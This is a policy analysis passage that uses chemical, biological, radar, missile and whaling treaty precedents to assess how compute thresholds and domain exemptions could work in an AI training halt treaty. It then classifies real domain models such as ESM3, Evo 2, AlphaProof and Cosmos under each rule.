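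## Whether purpose exemptions hold: chemicals, pathogens, radars, rockets and whaling

Poisons are far more common than the few materials nuclear inspectors deal with, and industry can't do without many of them. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, for example, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore makes its ban depend on what a chemical is for.

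### The "types and quantities" test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against poisons; military uses that don't rely on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control. Diplomats call this rule the "general purpose criterion", a term unrelated to general-purpose AI models.

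The "types and quantities" of the chemical must also fit the purpose, so good intentions alone are not enough. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine clearly meets this requirement, but if it held a century's supply, its owners would have to explain why, and inspectors could reject the explanation without knowing what anyone intended.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, so it applies even to poisons the negotiators had never heard of. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the treaty's lists. It was still a chemical weapon under Article II, and member states added such agents to the lists the following year.

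Inspectors use those lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. UK government (2016) guidance says Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 chemicals could serve as weapons but also have limited commercial uses. The table gives the main limits for both, with chlorine for comparison.

| Category | Example | Declare a site above | Inspect a site above |
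|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g a year for research or medicine | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, which causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| On no schedule | Chlorine | No limit | No limit |

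For Schedule 1, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a further limit of one tonne per country and permits only research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. A country's main production site may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or run its production lines continuously, so it would be poorly suited to making weapons even if the government changed its mind. At smaller sites, inspectors check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", so they judge purpose partly by quantity.

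The Schedule 2 rules leave more to the company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the company must declare what it uses each chemical for, and inspectors compare its records with that declaration. They also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice and can normally stay no more than 96 hours.

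The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds excuse small users from paperwork but not from the ban. A laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin for research needn't declare it, but making 50 grams for an attack is still illegal. The MIRI draft, by contrast, doesn't restrict training below 10^22 FLOP. A halt treaty could instead follow the convention by forbidding anyone to train a model intended for work on superintelligence, whatever its size, and using FLOP only to decide whom to inspect. That would cover a dangerous small model, though prosecutors would have to prove intent.

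The schedules also show how a treaty can fix a rule that blocks harmless work. Countries must normally give 30 days' notice before sending each other a Schedule 1 chemical. One of these is saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for testing. Countries can now send up to 5 milligrams of it for medical or diagnostic purposes and report the transfer when it happens. Because the exemption specifies one substance, one kind of use and a maximum amount, it is much harder to stretch to cover other work than the words "medical technology".

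Quantity is a better guide to purpose in chemistry than in AI. Armies need tonnes of poison, while research laboratories usually need grams. But a drug company and an AI company might both need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. For a compute limit to work like the schedules, officials would have to know roughly how much compute a drug model needs and how much would be suspicious.

The test also doesn't help much where the permitted use is large. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns. The purpose test clearly made these attacks illegal. But chlorine wasn't on any of the Convention's schedules, and Syria needed it for its water supply, so tracking the amount it held would have given little warning.

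### The police exemption and the Moscow theatre

The Convention does not list the chemicals that police may use. It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unscheduled chemicals whose effects start quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. It forbids armies to use them "as a method of warfare", according to the text published by NTI. But it permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may also use toxic chemicals for other purposes, perhaps including chemicals stronger than riot control agents.

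In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas and the poor medical care that followed. British government scientists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful relatives of fentanyl, on survivors' clothing and in one survivor's urine.

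Russia could plausibly call the operation law enforcement. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the planning of the rescue but did not rule that using the gas was itself unlawful. But the court was applying human rights law, and the question under the Chemical Weapons Convention remained unsettled for another decade.

Member states finally answered it in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), deciding that releasing such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Their scientific advisers had warned of "a very low safety margin", because the aerosol spreads unevenly and people react differently to the same dose. A dose strong enough to put a gunman to sleep quickly can kill a hostage nearer the vent.

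The decision replaces an argument about motives with two facts chemists can check: how the chemical acts and how police release it. Russia objected that the decision does not say which chemicals it bans. Its envoy told TASS that there are about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and other fields. The objection has some force if police want to know whether a borderline chemical counts, but less as a defence of farming or medicine, because the decision expressly does not affect other permitted uses.

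The decision passed by 85 votes to 10. According to a US government report on the Iran Watch website, it was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The legal blog Law in Action notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound by it. Even so, a state that now claims the police exemption for a gas like the one used in Moscow has to argue against a position that 85 states voted for.

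Russia had one vote among the members of the OPCW and lost, but a similar clarification might be impossible under the MIRI draft. If an American or Chinese laboratory claimed that its AI research was permitted "scientific discovery", its government could veto any decision that narrowed the phrase.

### Pathogens without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. Article I bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the treaty has no schedules, tonnage thresholds or inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

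Quantities would in any case be hard to police. One gram of bacteria becomes a tonne after about 20 doublings, given enough tank space and food. A government could keep a small, legal collection for vaccine research and grow a weapon from it later. Model weights are more like bacteria than sarin in this respect, since a thief can make a thousand copies from one.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, which employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its institutes did real medical research, while others developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was equipped to make anthrax by the tonne.

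Outsiders had some clues. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, told Congress that the Soviet Union maintained an illegal biological weapons capability, which might include advanced agents "about which we have little knowledge". The United States was right about the programme but couldn't prove it to a sceptic. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

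Here the exemption helped conceal the work the treaty prohibited. Inspectors might also have struggled to detect it, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant need much of the same equipment. But on routine visits they could at least have asked why a maker of medicines needed so much fermentation capacity. The case counts strongly against any AI exemption that rests on a declaration alone. It also supports protecting whistleblowers, since a person inside the programme revealed work that satellites couldn't detect.

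### A radar limit with an exemption for space

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which sharply restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each side feared that a country with good defences might strike first. Interceptor missiles are fairly quick to build, but the large radars that guide them take years, so the negotiators limited the radars as well.

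They were most concerned about phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) contains the rule, Agreed Statement F. Neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a "potential" above three million, where

potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres).

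More power puts more energy on a distant target, and a larger antenna collects more of the echo. A radar that emits 30,000 watts on average from an antenna 10 metres square is exactly at the limit:

30,000 × (10 × 10) = 3,000,000.

Doubling the antenna's width and height quadruples its area and puts the radar at four times the limit. A single number thus serves as a proxy for the radar's capability, much as FLOP do for a model's.

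The negotiators based the number on existing equipment. Another agreed statement assigned a potential of three million to the smaller of the two large radars that each side could have at a missile field. The phrase "is considered for purposes of the Treaty" made this the official value, even if measurements differed. A halt could similarly assign an agreed figure to each model whose training compute is secret or disputed.

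Statement F had exceptions for radars at permitted defence sites and test ranges. Early-warning radars, which detect an attack but should not direct the defence, could exceed the limit if they stood on the edge of the country and faced outward. Radars that tracked objects in outer space or helped verify arms control agreements were also exempt, and could stand anywhere, face in any direction and be of any size.

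In 1983, the United States found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. It would have been illegal as an early-warning radar, but Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

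The claim was hard to dismiss on technical grounds alone. As Reagan acknowledged, all such radars can accurately track large numbers of objects, so this one could presumably have tracked satellites. His government relied instead on circumstantial evidence. The radar looked like Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, and its beam would close the last gap in their coverage. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) called the American position "not unreasonable" but argued that the Soviets would not technically break the treaty until the radar worked as an early-warning station. If that were right, nobody could have objected until the radar was ready to use.

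Soviet officials knew their explanation was false. In an internal note, Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

The radar's builders may have had an ordinary reason for breaking the rule. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, cites a 1986 CIA report which concluded that the radar was for early warning and stood inland to save money and to be near transport. Reagan's public report instead treated it as a possible step towards defending the whole country. The exemption may have hidden a cheaper early-warning station rather than a missile shield, but the builders still put a powerful radar where the treaty was meant to keep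 one out.

In September 1987, Soviet officials let American members of Congress and journalists visit the site. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs, and the following month Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year pause in construction. The visit did not settle the dispute. In November, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memo on what Moscow might get in return for giving up the radar, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, now published by the National Security Archive. One option was a mutual promise not to leave the treaty for ten years.

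The memo in turn accused the United States of breaching the treaty by replacing old early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain with phased-array ones. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's own territory. Washington said it was modernising radars it already had. A halt that let companies keep their existing models would probably cause similar disputes about when an improved model became a new one.

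Moscow next tried to give the station the purpose it had falsely claimed for it. In 1988, Gorbachev offered to hand the station to an international space agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*. The United States refused, because anyone who controlled the station later could use it for its original purpose. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States insisted that the radar be dismantled and said that it could not conclude new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar existed.

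Shevardnadze conceded in October 1989 that the radar, which he called "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Workers had begun dismantling the radar by May 1990, and it never operated.

Of these cases, Krasnoyarsk is the most similar to a compute threshold with a domain exemption. The limit worked well, because a building 30 storeys high was difficult to hide and nobody seriously disputed that the radar exceeded the limit. The argument was entirely about the exemption, for which the treaty had no measurable test. It lasted six years and ended mainly because the Soviet Union wanted better relations and further treaties. A government that cared less about those goals might have kept its radar.

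The exemption for early-warning radars caused less trouble because it depended on where a radar was and which way it faced. Reagan's report says that three new Soviet radars met those conditions, so they were legal even though Reagan suspected that their main purpose was to help with missile defence.

An AI treaty can exempt training runs by their purpose or by features that inspectors can check. An exemption for "medical technology" resembles the one for "tracking objects in outer space", because a general model can do medical work just as the Krasnoyarsk radar could track satellites. An exemption for runs that use only listed data is closer to the rule on early-warning radars, because inspectors can check the data. It also needs a limit on compute, which the carve-out clause in the MIRI draft lacks. Statement F also set no ceiling for space radars.

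In 1972, American negotiators also proposed using a list of observable events to decide when ordinary equipment had been "tested in an ABM mode", such as a radar taking measurements on a test warhead re-entering the atmosphere. An AI treaty could define a breach of a medical exemption similarly. The exemption might lapse if the developer trained the model on software, connected it to a coding tool or let its AI researchers use it. Inspectors could check for each of these events without having to judge the developer's intent.

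### "Capable of" and "designed to be capable of"

A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit uses most of the same technology as a long-range missile, including powerful engines, accurate guidance and stages that separate in flight. A missile also needs a warhead casing that survives re-entry. The UN Security Council has used three different wordings to address this overlap.

| Resolution | Wording | What has to be shown |
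|---|---|---|
| 1874 (2009), North Korea | No "launch using ballistic missile technology" | That the rocket used the technology |
| 1929 (2010), Iran | No activity related to missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | What the missile can carry, and how far |
| 2231 (2015), Iran | Calls on Iran to avoid activity related to missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons" | What the designers had in mind |

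In April 2009, North Korea launched a rocket and said it carried a communications satellite, so two months later the Council worded Resolution 1874 to ban such launches whatever the rocket carried. In February 2012, the United States and North Korea separately agreed on a pause in long-range missile launches. Within weeks, North Korea announced a satellite launch, which it said the deal did not cover. American diplomats said they had warned that any such launch would break the deal, and it collapsed.

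The main advantage of Resolution 1874 is that it leaves no room for that argument. It could not make North Korea obey, and the country put a reconnaissance satellite in orbit in 2023. The wording also covers far more than it needs to, since it forbids North Korea from launching even a weather satellite on its own rocket. The Council accepted the loss of such harmless launches for a country that had already tested nuclear weapons.

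On Iran, the Council moved the other way as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, changing its wording from missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons to missiles "designed to be capable of" doing so. Under the old wording, experts could compare a missile with a common export-control standard, which covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The new wording added a question about intent. The resolution also replaced a binding prohibition with a call for restraint.

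After Iran tested ballistic missiles in March 2016, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the missiles were inherently capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran replied that it had designed them for conventional warheads, and Russia argued that nobody had shown otherwise. The words "designed to be" before "capable of" made both positions arguable. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the older resolutions, which say only "capable of". These took effect again in late September, but Iran, Russia and China reject the step as invalid, so governments now disagree about which wording applies.

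"Designed to be capable of" would be an especially weak test for AI. Engineers choose a missile's range and payload, but language models often gain abilities that nobody planned. A company could honestly say that it had designed a model to help office workers, even if the model turned out to be excellent at AI research. Drafters should therefore write "capable of" and accept the problems of capability testing. For general language models above the limit, they could follow the North Korean wording and disregard purpose.

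### Scientific whaling in court

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. But the 1946 whaling convention lets each government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". A committee of scientists can comment on a permit but can't refuse it. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and sold the meat.

Japan's second research whaling programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 with a planned annual catch of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling. In March 2014, the court ruled for Australia by 12 votes to 4.

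The judges asked whether JARPA II's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". They did not try to discover Japan's real motive or define science, and they accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research. Selling meat did not by itself disqualify it, because the convention requires whalers to make use of the whales they kill. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

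Japan failed that test on several points. It had hardly examined whether researchers could learn the same things without killing whales. It could not clearly explain why it had set a target of 850 minke whales, roughly twice that of the first programme, or why it hadn't waited for a review of that programme before starting a larger one. By its own statistics, the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to answer some of its questions.

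Japan's actual catch further weakened its case. Over the first seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in some later seasons it caught fewer than 300 minkes. Protest ships explained part of the shortfall, but Japan also maintained that the smaller catch still gave useful results, which suggested that it had never needed 850 minkes. After killing about 3,600 minkes, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's stated objectives.

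The judges' test exposed a weak justification, but the ruling had a limited effect. Japan cancelled JARPA II, then started a new programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minkes a year. The same year, it withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, as it was free to do, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

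### Applying the reasonableness test to a drug model

Officials could put similar questions to the drug company that wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. They would start with how it chose the size. The protein databases hold about 1.4 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for language models, which may not suit proteins, is 20 tokens for each parameter. That suggests a model with 70 billion parameters and a run of

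6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP,

less than an eighth of what the company wants. It might have a good answer, such as a large collection of simulated molecules. Officials could then examine that collection and decide whether it accounts for the difference.

They should also ask whether a smaller run would do, just as the judges in the whaling case asked whether non-lethal research would. The company could train small models first and measure how much they improve with more compute. In the invented results below, each tenfold increase in compute brings half the gain of the one before.

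| Training compute (FLOP) | Correct predictions of binding |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 70% (measured) |
| 10^22 | 76% (measured) |
| 10^23 | 79% (measured) |
| 10^24 | 80.5% (forecast) |
| 5 × 10^24 | 81.1% (forecast) |

If the company had said beforehand that it needed 80%, a run at the strict threshold would be enough, and it could not justify one five times as large. It could still argue that another 0.6 percentage points would save expensive laboratory work. Officials should make the company name its target before the pilot runs. Otherwise, it could choose a target that required the largest model.

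Officials should also consider later evidence. If the company stopped at 10^24 FLOP and said that was enough, its next request for a larger run would deserve more doubt. If it finished the run and produced no drug candidates or papers, officials could refuse to renew its licence. Honest projects can also fail, so poor results should prompt questions rather than an automatic penalty.

The court took almost four years to decide the whaling case, and Japan kept whaling in the meantime. The drug run would take only 146 days on 1,000 H100s, so officials would have to apply the test before training began, with independent scientists checking the company's calculations. They should also not copy the rule that let Japan issue its own permits.

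This test would probably have exposed Krasnoyarsk, because a radar meant for tracking satellites had no obvious need to look low across Siberia towards the north-east. It works less well when the declared purpose is genuine. Suppose the hospitals show that they need 5 × 10^24 FLOP because smaller models miss too many diagnoses, and that a model must understand ordinary language to read patients' records. Their design would be reasonable for its stated aim, but the model might still be general-purpose.

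## Where the tests disagree about actual models

Invented cases like the hospitals' diagnostic model can make the tests look further apart than they are, so it is worth classifying models that people have really built. The table below does this for ten of them. Each column treats one test as the only rule in force:

- The compute ban forbids a developer from using more than 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the MIRI draft.
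- The data rule permits unlimited training on listed domain data but caps training on anything else at 10^22 FLOP, including training that a model inherits from an earlier one.
- The generality test forbids models that score above 15% on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. That limit falls in the gap between narrow models and GPT-4.
- The purpose licence permits any model whose developer could truthfully declare a specialised use that officials would probably accept.
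- The European criterion combines its 10^23 FLOP line with the condition on language, image or video output, and leaves out narrow models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ban | Data rule | Generality test | Purpose licence | European criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, protein structures | 10^23 or less (estimate) | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Not general |
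| ESM3, proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits | Not general |
| Evo 2, genomes | 2.1 × 10^24 (estimate) | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits | Not general |
| Aurora, weather | 6 × 10^21 (estimate) | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Not general |
| Whisper large-v3, speech | 10^22 (estimate) | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Not general |
| OpenVLA, robot control | 10^22, plus 8.4 × 10^22 inherited (estimates) | Permits | Forbids | Needs testing | Permits | Not general |
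| Cosmos, video | Above 10^24 (estimate) | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits | General |
| AlphaProof, formal mathematics | Above 10^24 (estimate) | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits | May meet it, but probably narrow |
| Galactica-120B, scientific text | 3.2 × 10^23 (estimate) | Permits | Forbids | Uncertain | Permits | General |
| gpt-oss-120B, general language | 5 × 10^24 (estimate) | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Refuses | General |

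All five rules agree on AlphaFold 3, Aurora, Whisper and gpt-oss-120B, but disagree on the other six models. The purpose licence excludes only gpt-oss-120B, and a company could probably get even that model approved by adapting it for hospitals and calling it a medical assistant.

### How firm the compute figures are

ESM3's total comes from its developer, the company EvolutionaryScale. For Evo 2, NVIDIA gives a dataset of 8.85 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from about 128,000 genomes. The model has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives

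6 × (40 × 10^9) × (8.85 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

AlphaFold 3's figure is inferred from ESM3's. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. If ESM3, a protein language model, took about 10^24 FLOP, AlphaFold 3 probably took around 10^23 or less.

The weather, speech, robot and video entries are even rougher, because they rest on model sizes or chip time rather than published FLOP totals. Microsoft trained Aurora on 32 A100 chips for about two and a half weeks, which at 40% utilisation comes to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on some 5 million hours of audio, in two passes. Its encoder has about 640 million parameters and divides each second of audio into 50 pieces, which gives about 7 × 10^21 FLOP before counting the decoder. That estimate could be too low by a factor of ten or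 more, in which case Whisper might meet the European compute condition. It would still not be classified as general-purpose, because it counts as a narrow model even though it translates speech into English as well as transcribing it.

NVIDIA used 10,000 H100s over three months for its whole Cosmos family of video models. At 40% utilisation, that is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the largest model would have broken the compute ban if it took even a thirtieth of that total, or 10^24 FLOP.

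### ESM3 and Evo 2: forbidden for size alone

The compute ban is most clearly wrong for the two large biological models. Neither can write a sentence or a line of code, and every other test permits them. A halt aimed at superintelligence should not cover them. A government more worried about engineered viruses would want to stop these models, but the ban would do so only because of their size, and it would also stop a weather model of the same size.

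ESM3 exceeds the limit by 7%. Its developers could have complied by training on about 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion, probably without much loss. Evo 2's developers would have had to give up more than half their data or build a smaller model. A count of forbidden models therefore won't show how much harder it is for some projects to comply than for others.

The data rule permits both models only if drafters word its list of allowed data carefully. ESM3 learned from more than amino-acid sequences. According to *ESM3 suplement*, a technical appendix on the model, its inputs can also include descriptions of what a protein does. The developers reduced each description to keywords and converted these to eight codes for each amino acid, with about 255 possible values per code. They also added up to 16 labels from a catalogue of 1,478 protein features. People wrote the original descriptions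 in English, but the model receives only the codes. A list limited to "amino-acid sequences" would forbid ESM3 for no good reason, while one that allowed "annotations" of any kind might permit whole paragraphs of text.

### Robots that start from a language model

OpenVLA turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Its developers, a group of universities and companies, started with a model built on Llama 2 7B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. They used 64 A100s for 14 days, or about 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Meta had already used about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train Llama 2 to predict text.

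The compute ban counts only the new run and permits it. The data rule forbids it because the base model was trained on eight times the permitted amount of general text. The European criterion doesn't cover the model, since the combined compute of both stages falls just short of 10^23 and the model produces movements rather than language.

The right answer depends on how much of Llama 2's general ability remains in OpenVLA. Researchers who have tested such models report that training them on robot actions usually destroys much of their ability to answer questions. If so, the data rule is too broad here, although brief retraining might restore some of the ability. Llama 2 7B is also weak by current standards and anyone can download it, so forbidding OpenVLA would protect very little.

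The same design is more worrying when the base model is strong. EMMA, an experimental driving system from Waymo, starts from Google's Gemini and writes its planned route as text. A carve-out for self-driving vehicles could permit further training of one of the world's most capable general models, a bad case of under-inclusion. A company could avoid this by training a driving model from scratch, but it would lose the language model's knowledge, which helps in unusual situations such as reading a handwritten road sign.

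Robot and driving companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to settle such cases. Epoch AI notes that robotics developers typically collect their own proprietary data, and that makers of commercial video generators usually do not disclose their datasets or hardware.

### Is a video model narrow?

The tests split differently on Cosmos, a model that predicts what a scene will look like next and that NVIDIA offers to companies training robots and self-driving cars. It would score perhaps 3% on the generality battery, for producing images, but it meets the European criterion because it makes video from text.

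The data rule forbids Cosmos for two reasons. Its videos show people, animals, machinery and landscapes, so a list that allowed only recordings from car sensors would exclude them. Its captions might fit under the cap, but a general vision-language model wrote them, so a rule against text from general models would forbid them.

Someone who judges danger by the ability to do AI research would say the compute ban and the data rule are too broad here. But some AI researchers think that learning to predict the physical world is a promising route to general intelligence, perhaps a better one than learning from text. Other AI systems can also practise in the world that such a model simulates. If those researchers are right, the generality test underrates these models, because it was designed around abilities that psychologists measure in people and puts little weight on predicting physical events.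 Better inspection would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how general intelligence will arise.

### AlphaProof and the counting of practice

AlphaProof proves mathematical statements written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a step towards systems capable of complex reasoning "in vast domains". A developer seeking a domain exemption would want to avoid describing its work this way.

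The model is small, with 3 billion parameters according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Most of its compute went into practice. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists 80,000 TPU-days for reinforcement learning and another 100,000 for translating problems into Lean. A TPU-day is a day's work by one of Google's AI chips, which perform between 200 and 900 trillion operations a second, depending on the generation. At 40% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took between 5.5 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two stages together took between 1.2 × 10^24 and 5.6 × 10^24. Kripner and Straka's comparisons with other provers imply a total closer to 10^25.

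AlphaProof therefore breaks the compute ban if officials count the translation work, but it may comply if they count only reinforcement learning. They would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate attempted proofs, since only some of those attempts changed the model's parameters.

The translation stage also complicates the data rule. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a model based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing some 80 million formal problems. An inspector who opened the files would see only formal mathematics, even though a general model wrote it. The data rule forbids AlphaProof if the list excludes either formal mathematics, as the cautious version discussed earlier does, or the output of general models.

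The European Commission's criterion is harder to apply, because it asks whether a model can generate language as text or audio. A Lean proof is text, though not in a language anyone speaks, so AlphaProof may meet this output condition. If it does, its developer would have to show that the model is narrow, which should not be hard, because it can't take a question in English.

Running AlphaProof can also involve training it. For each of its hardest problems, it generates many variants of the problem and does a new training run on them, which can take days. Under a hardwired pause that left only inference chips, mathematicians could still run AlphaProof, but without the method behind its best results.

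### Scientific text below the limit

Galactica-120B is the only model in the table that a compute ban permits but that counts as general-purpose under the European criterion. Its training on about 450 billion tokens, mostly scientific papers, took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's dataset lists it under both language and biology. The data rule forbids it because nearly all its training used text. A purpose licence would probably permit it as a tool for scientific discovery.

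The purpose licence is under-inclusive here, since a model that reads and writes English could be put to almost any use. The compute ban is less clearly mistaken. Galactica dates from 2022 and is much weaker than current models, and a supporter of the MIRI draft could fairly reply that the limit is meant to separate weak language models from strong ones, not to identify domain models. Permitting a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP becomes a mistake only as better methods produce stronger models with that much compute.

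Newer scientific models often begin with somebody else's general model. Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen3 and continued training on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. With 28 billion parameters active on each token, the extra training took about

6 × (28 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is below the strict threshold but more than eight times the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models. A treaty that copied only the strict threshold would have allowed it. So would Europe's one-third rule, since training Qwen3 itself took roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

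### Does domain training improve general reasoning?

An exemption for mathematics is safe only if a model can become very good at mathematics without becoming much better at everything else. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that whether this is possible depends on the training method.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 open-weight models that developers had trained for reasoning. It introduces a Transferability Index, which is roughly a model's relative gain in another area as a percentage of its relative gain in mathematics. A model that improved by 40% in mathematics and 10% in programming would score 25. A negative score means the model got worse outside mathematics. Some of the models had positive scores and others had negative scores.

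To find out why, the researchers trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compares five ways of teaching mathematics to models, using 5 mathematical and 8 general benchmarks. Further pre-training on mathematical text improved general reasoning somewhat. Training on short worked solutions helped little and often made general reasoning worse. Training on long step-by-step solutions and reinforcement learning helped most, because the models then reasoned at length in other subjects too.

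Both experiments began with models that could already use language. They are good evidence against exempting mathematical reinforcement learning on a general model, because the owner could use the exemption to improve the model's general reasoning. They provide little evidence about a prover trained from scratch on formal proofs, which has no other subjects where it could apply its skill. Nobody seems to have taken a large prover like this, taught it English and measured whether the mathematics gave it an advantage. That experiment would be cheap by the standards of this field, and it would do more than any argument to settle how a halt should treat AlphaProof.

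Narrow data may teach a model something general. In late 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University gave Evo 2 simple pattern puzzles encoded as strings of nucleotides. It solved more of them when its input included more worked examples, much as language models did with the same puzzles in text. This is some evidence that a model trained on genomes can learn about more than genomes, and generality tests written in English could not have detected it. Learning a pattern from a few examples is still far from doing AI research, and it doesn't make Evo 2 dangerous.

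Excluding general models would make provers for formal mathematics noticeably weaker. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof as a small, open prover that does not start from an existing language model. It solves 50.8% of the problems in the test half of MiniF2F, a standard collection of formal problems, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model, solves 99.6%. Another prover, BFS-Prover-V2, solves 86.1% by itself and 95.1% when Gemini plans its proofs. Researchers have also begun to use general models directly. *Formal Conjectures*, for example, tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the same kind of task as AlphaProof.

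Even NanoProof began with 10 billion tokens of mathematical and computing text from the web. A closed list would forbid that, but a cap of 10^22 FLOP would allow it, because training on 10 billion tokens would stay under the cap for any model with fewer than about 167 billion parameters. Mathematicians could therefore keep provers of this type under a halt. They could not build new ones on strong language models, however, and would lose some useful work on checking software, including software that AI systems write.

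In robotics, by contrast, the available results suggest that models lose general abilities as they learn to control robots. An exemption for training on robot data therefore looks safer than one for mathematical reinforcement learning, as long as it doesn't also cover training the underlying language model.

### How many models would a compute-only rule stop?

There is no public count of domain models above each threshold, but several sources allow an estimate. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 221 models that had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by October 2024, 127 of them confirmed and 94 probable. Of the 221, 198 were language models. The other 23, about 10%, included video generators, biological models and robot controllers. In Epoch AI's April 2024 count, 7 of 81 confirmed models, or 9%, were not trained on language or text.

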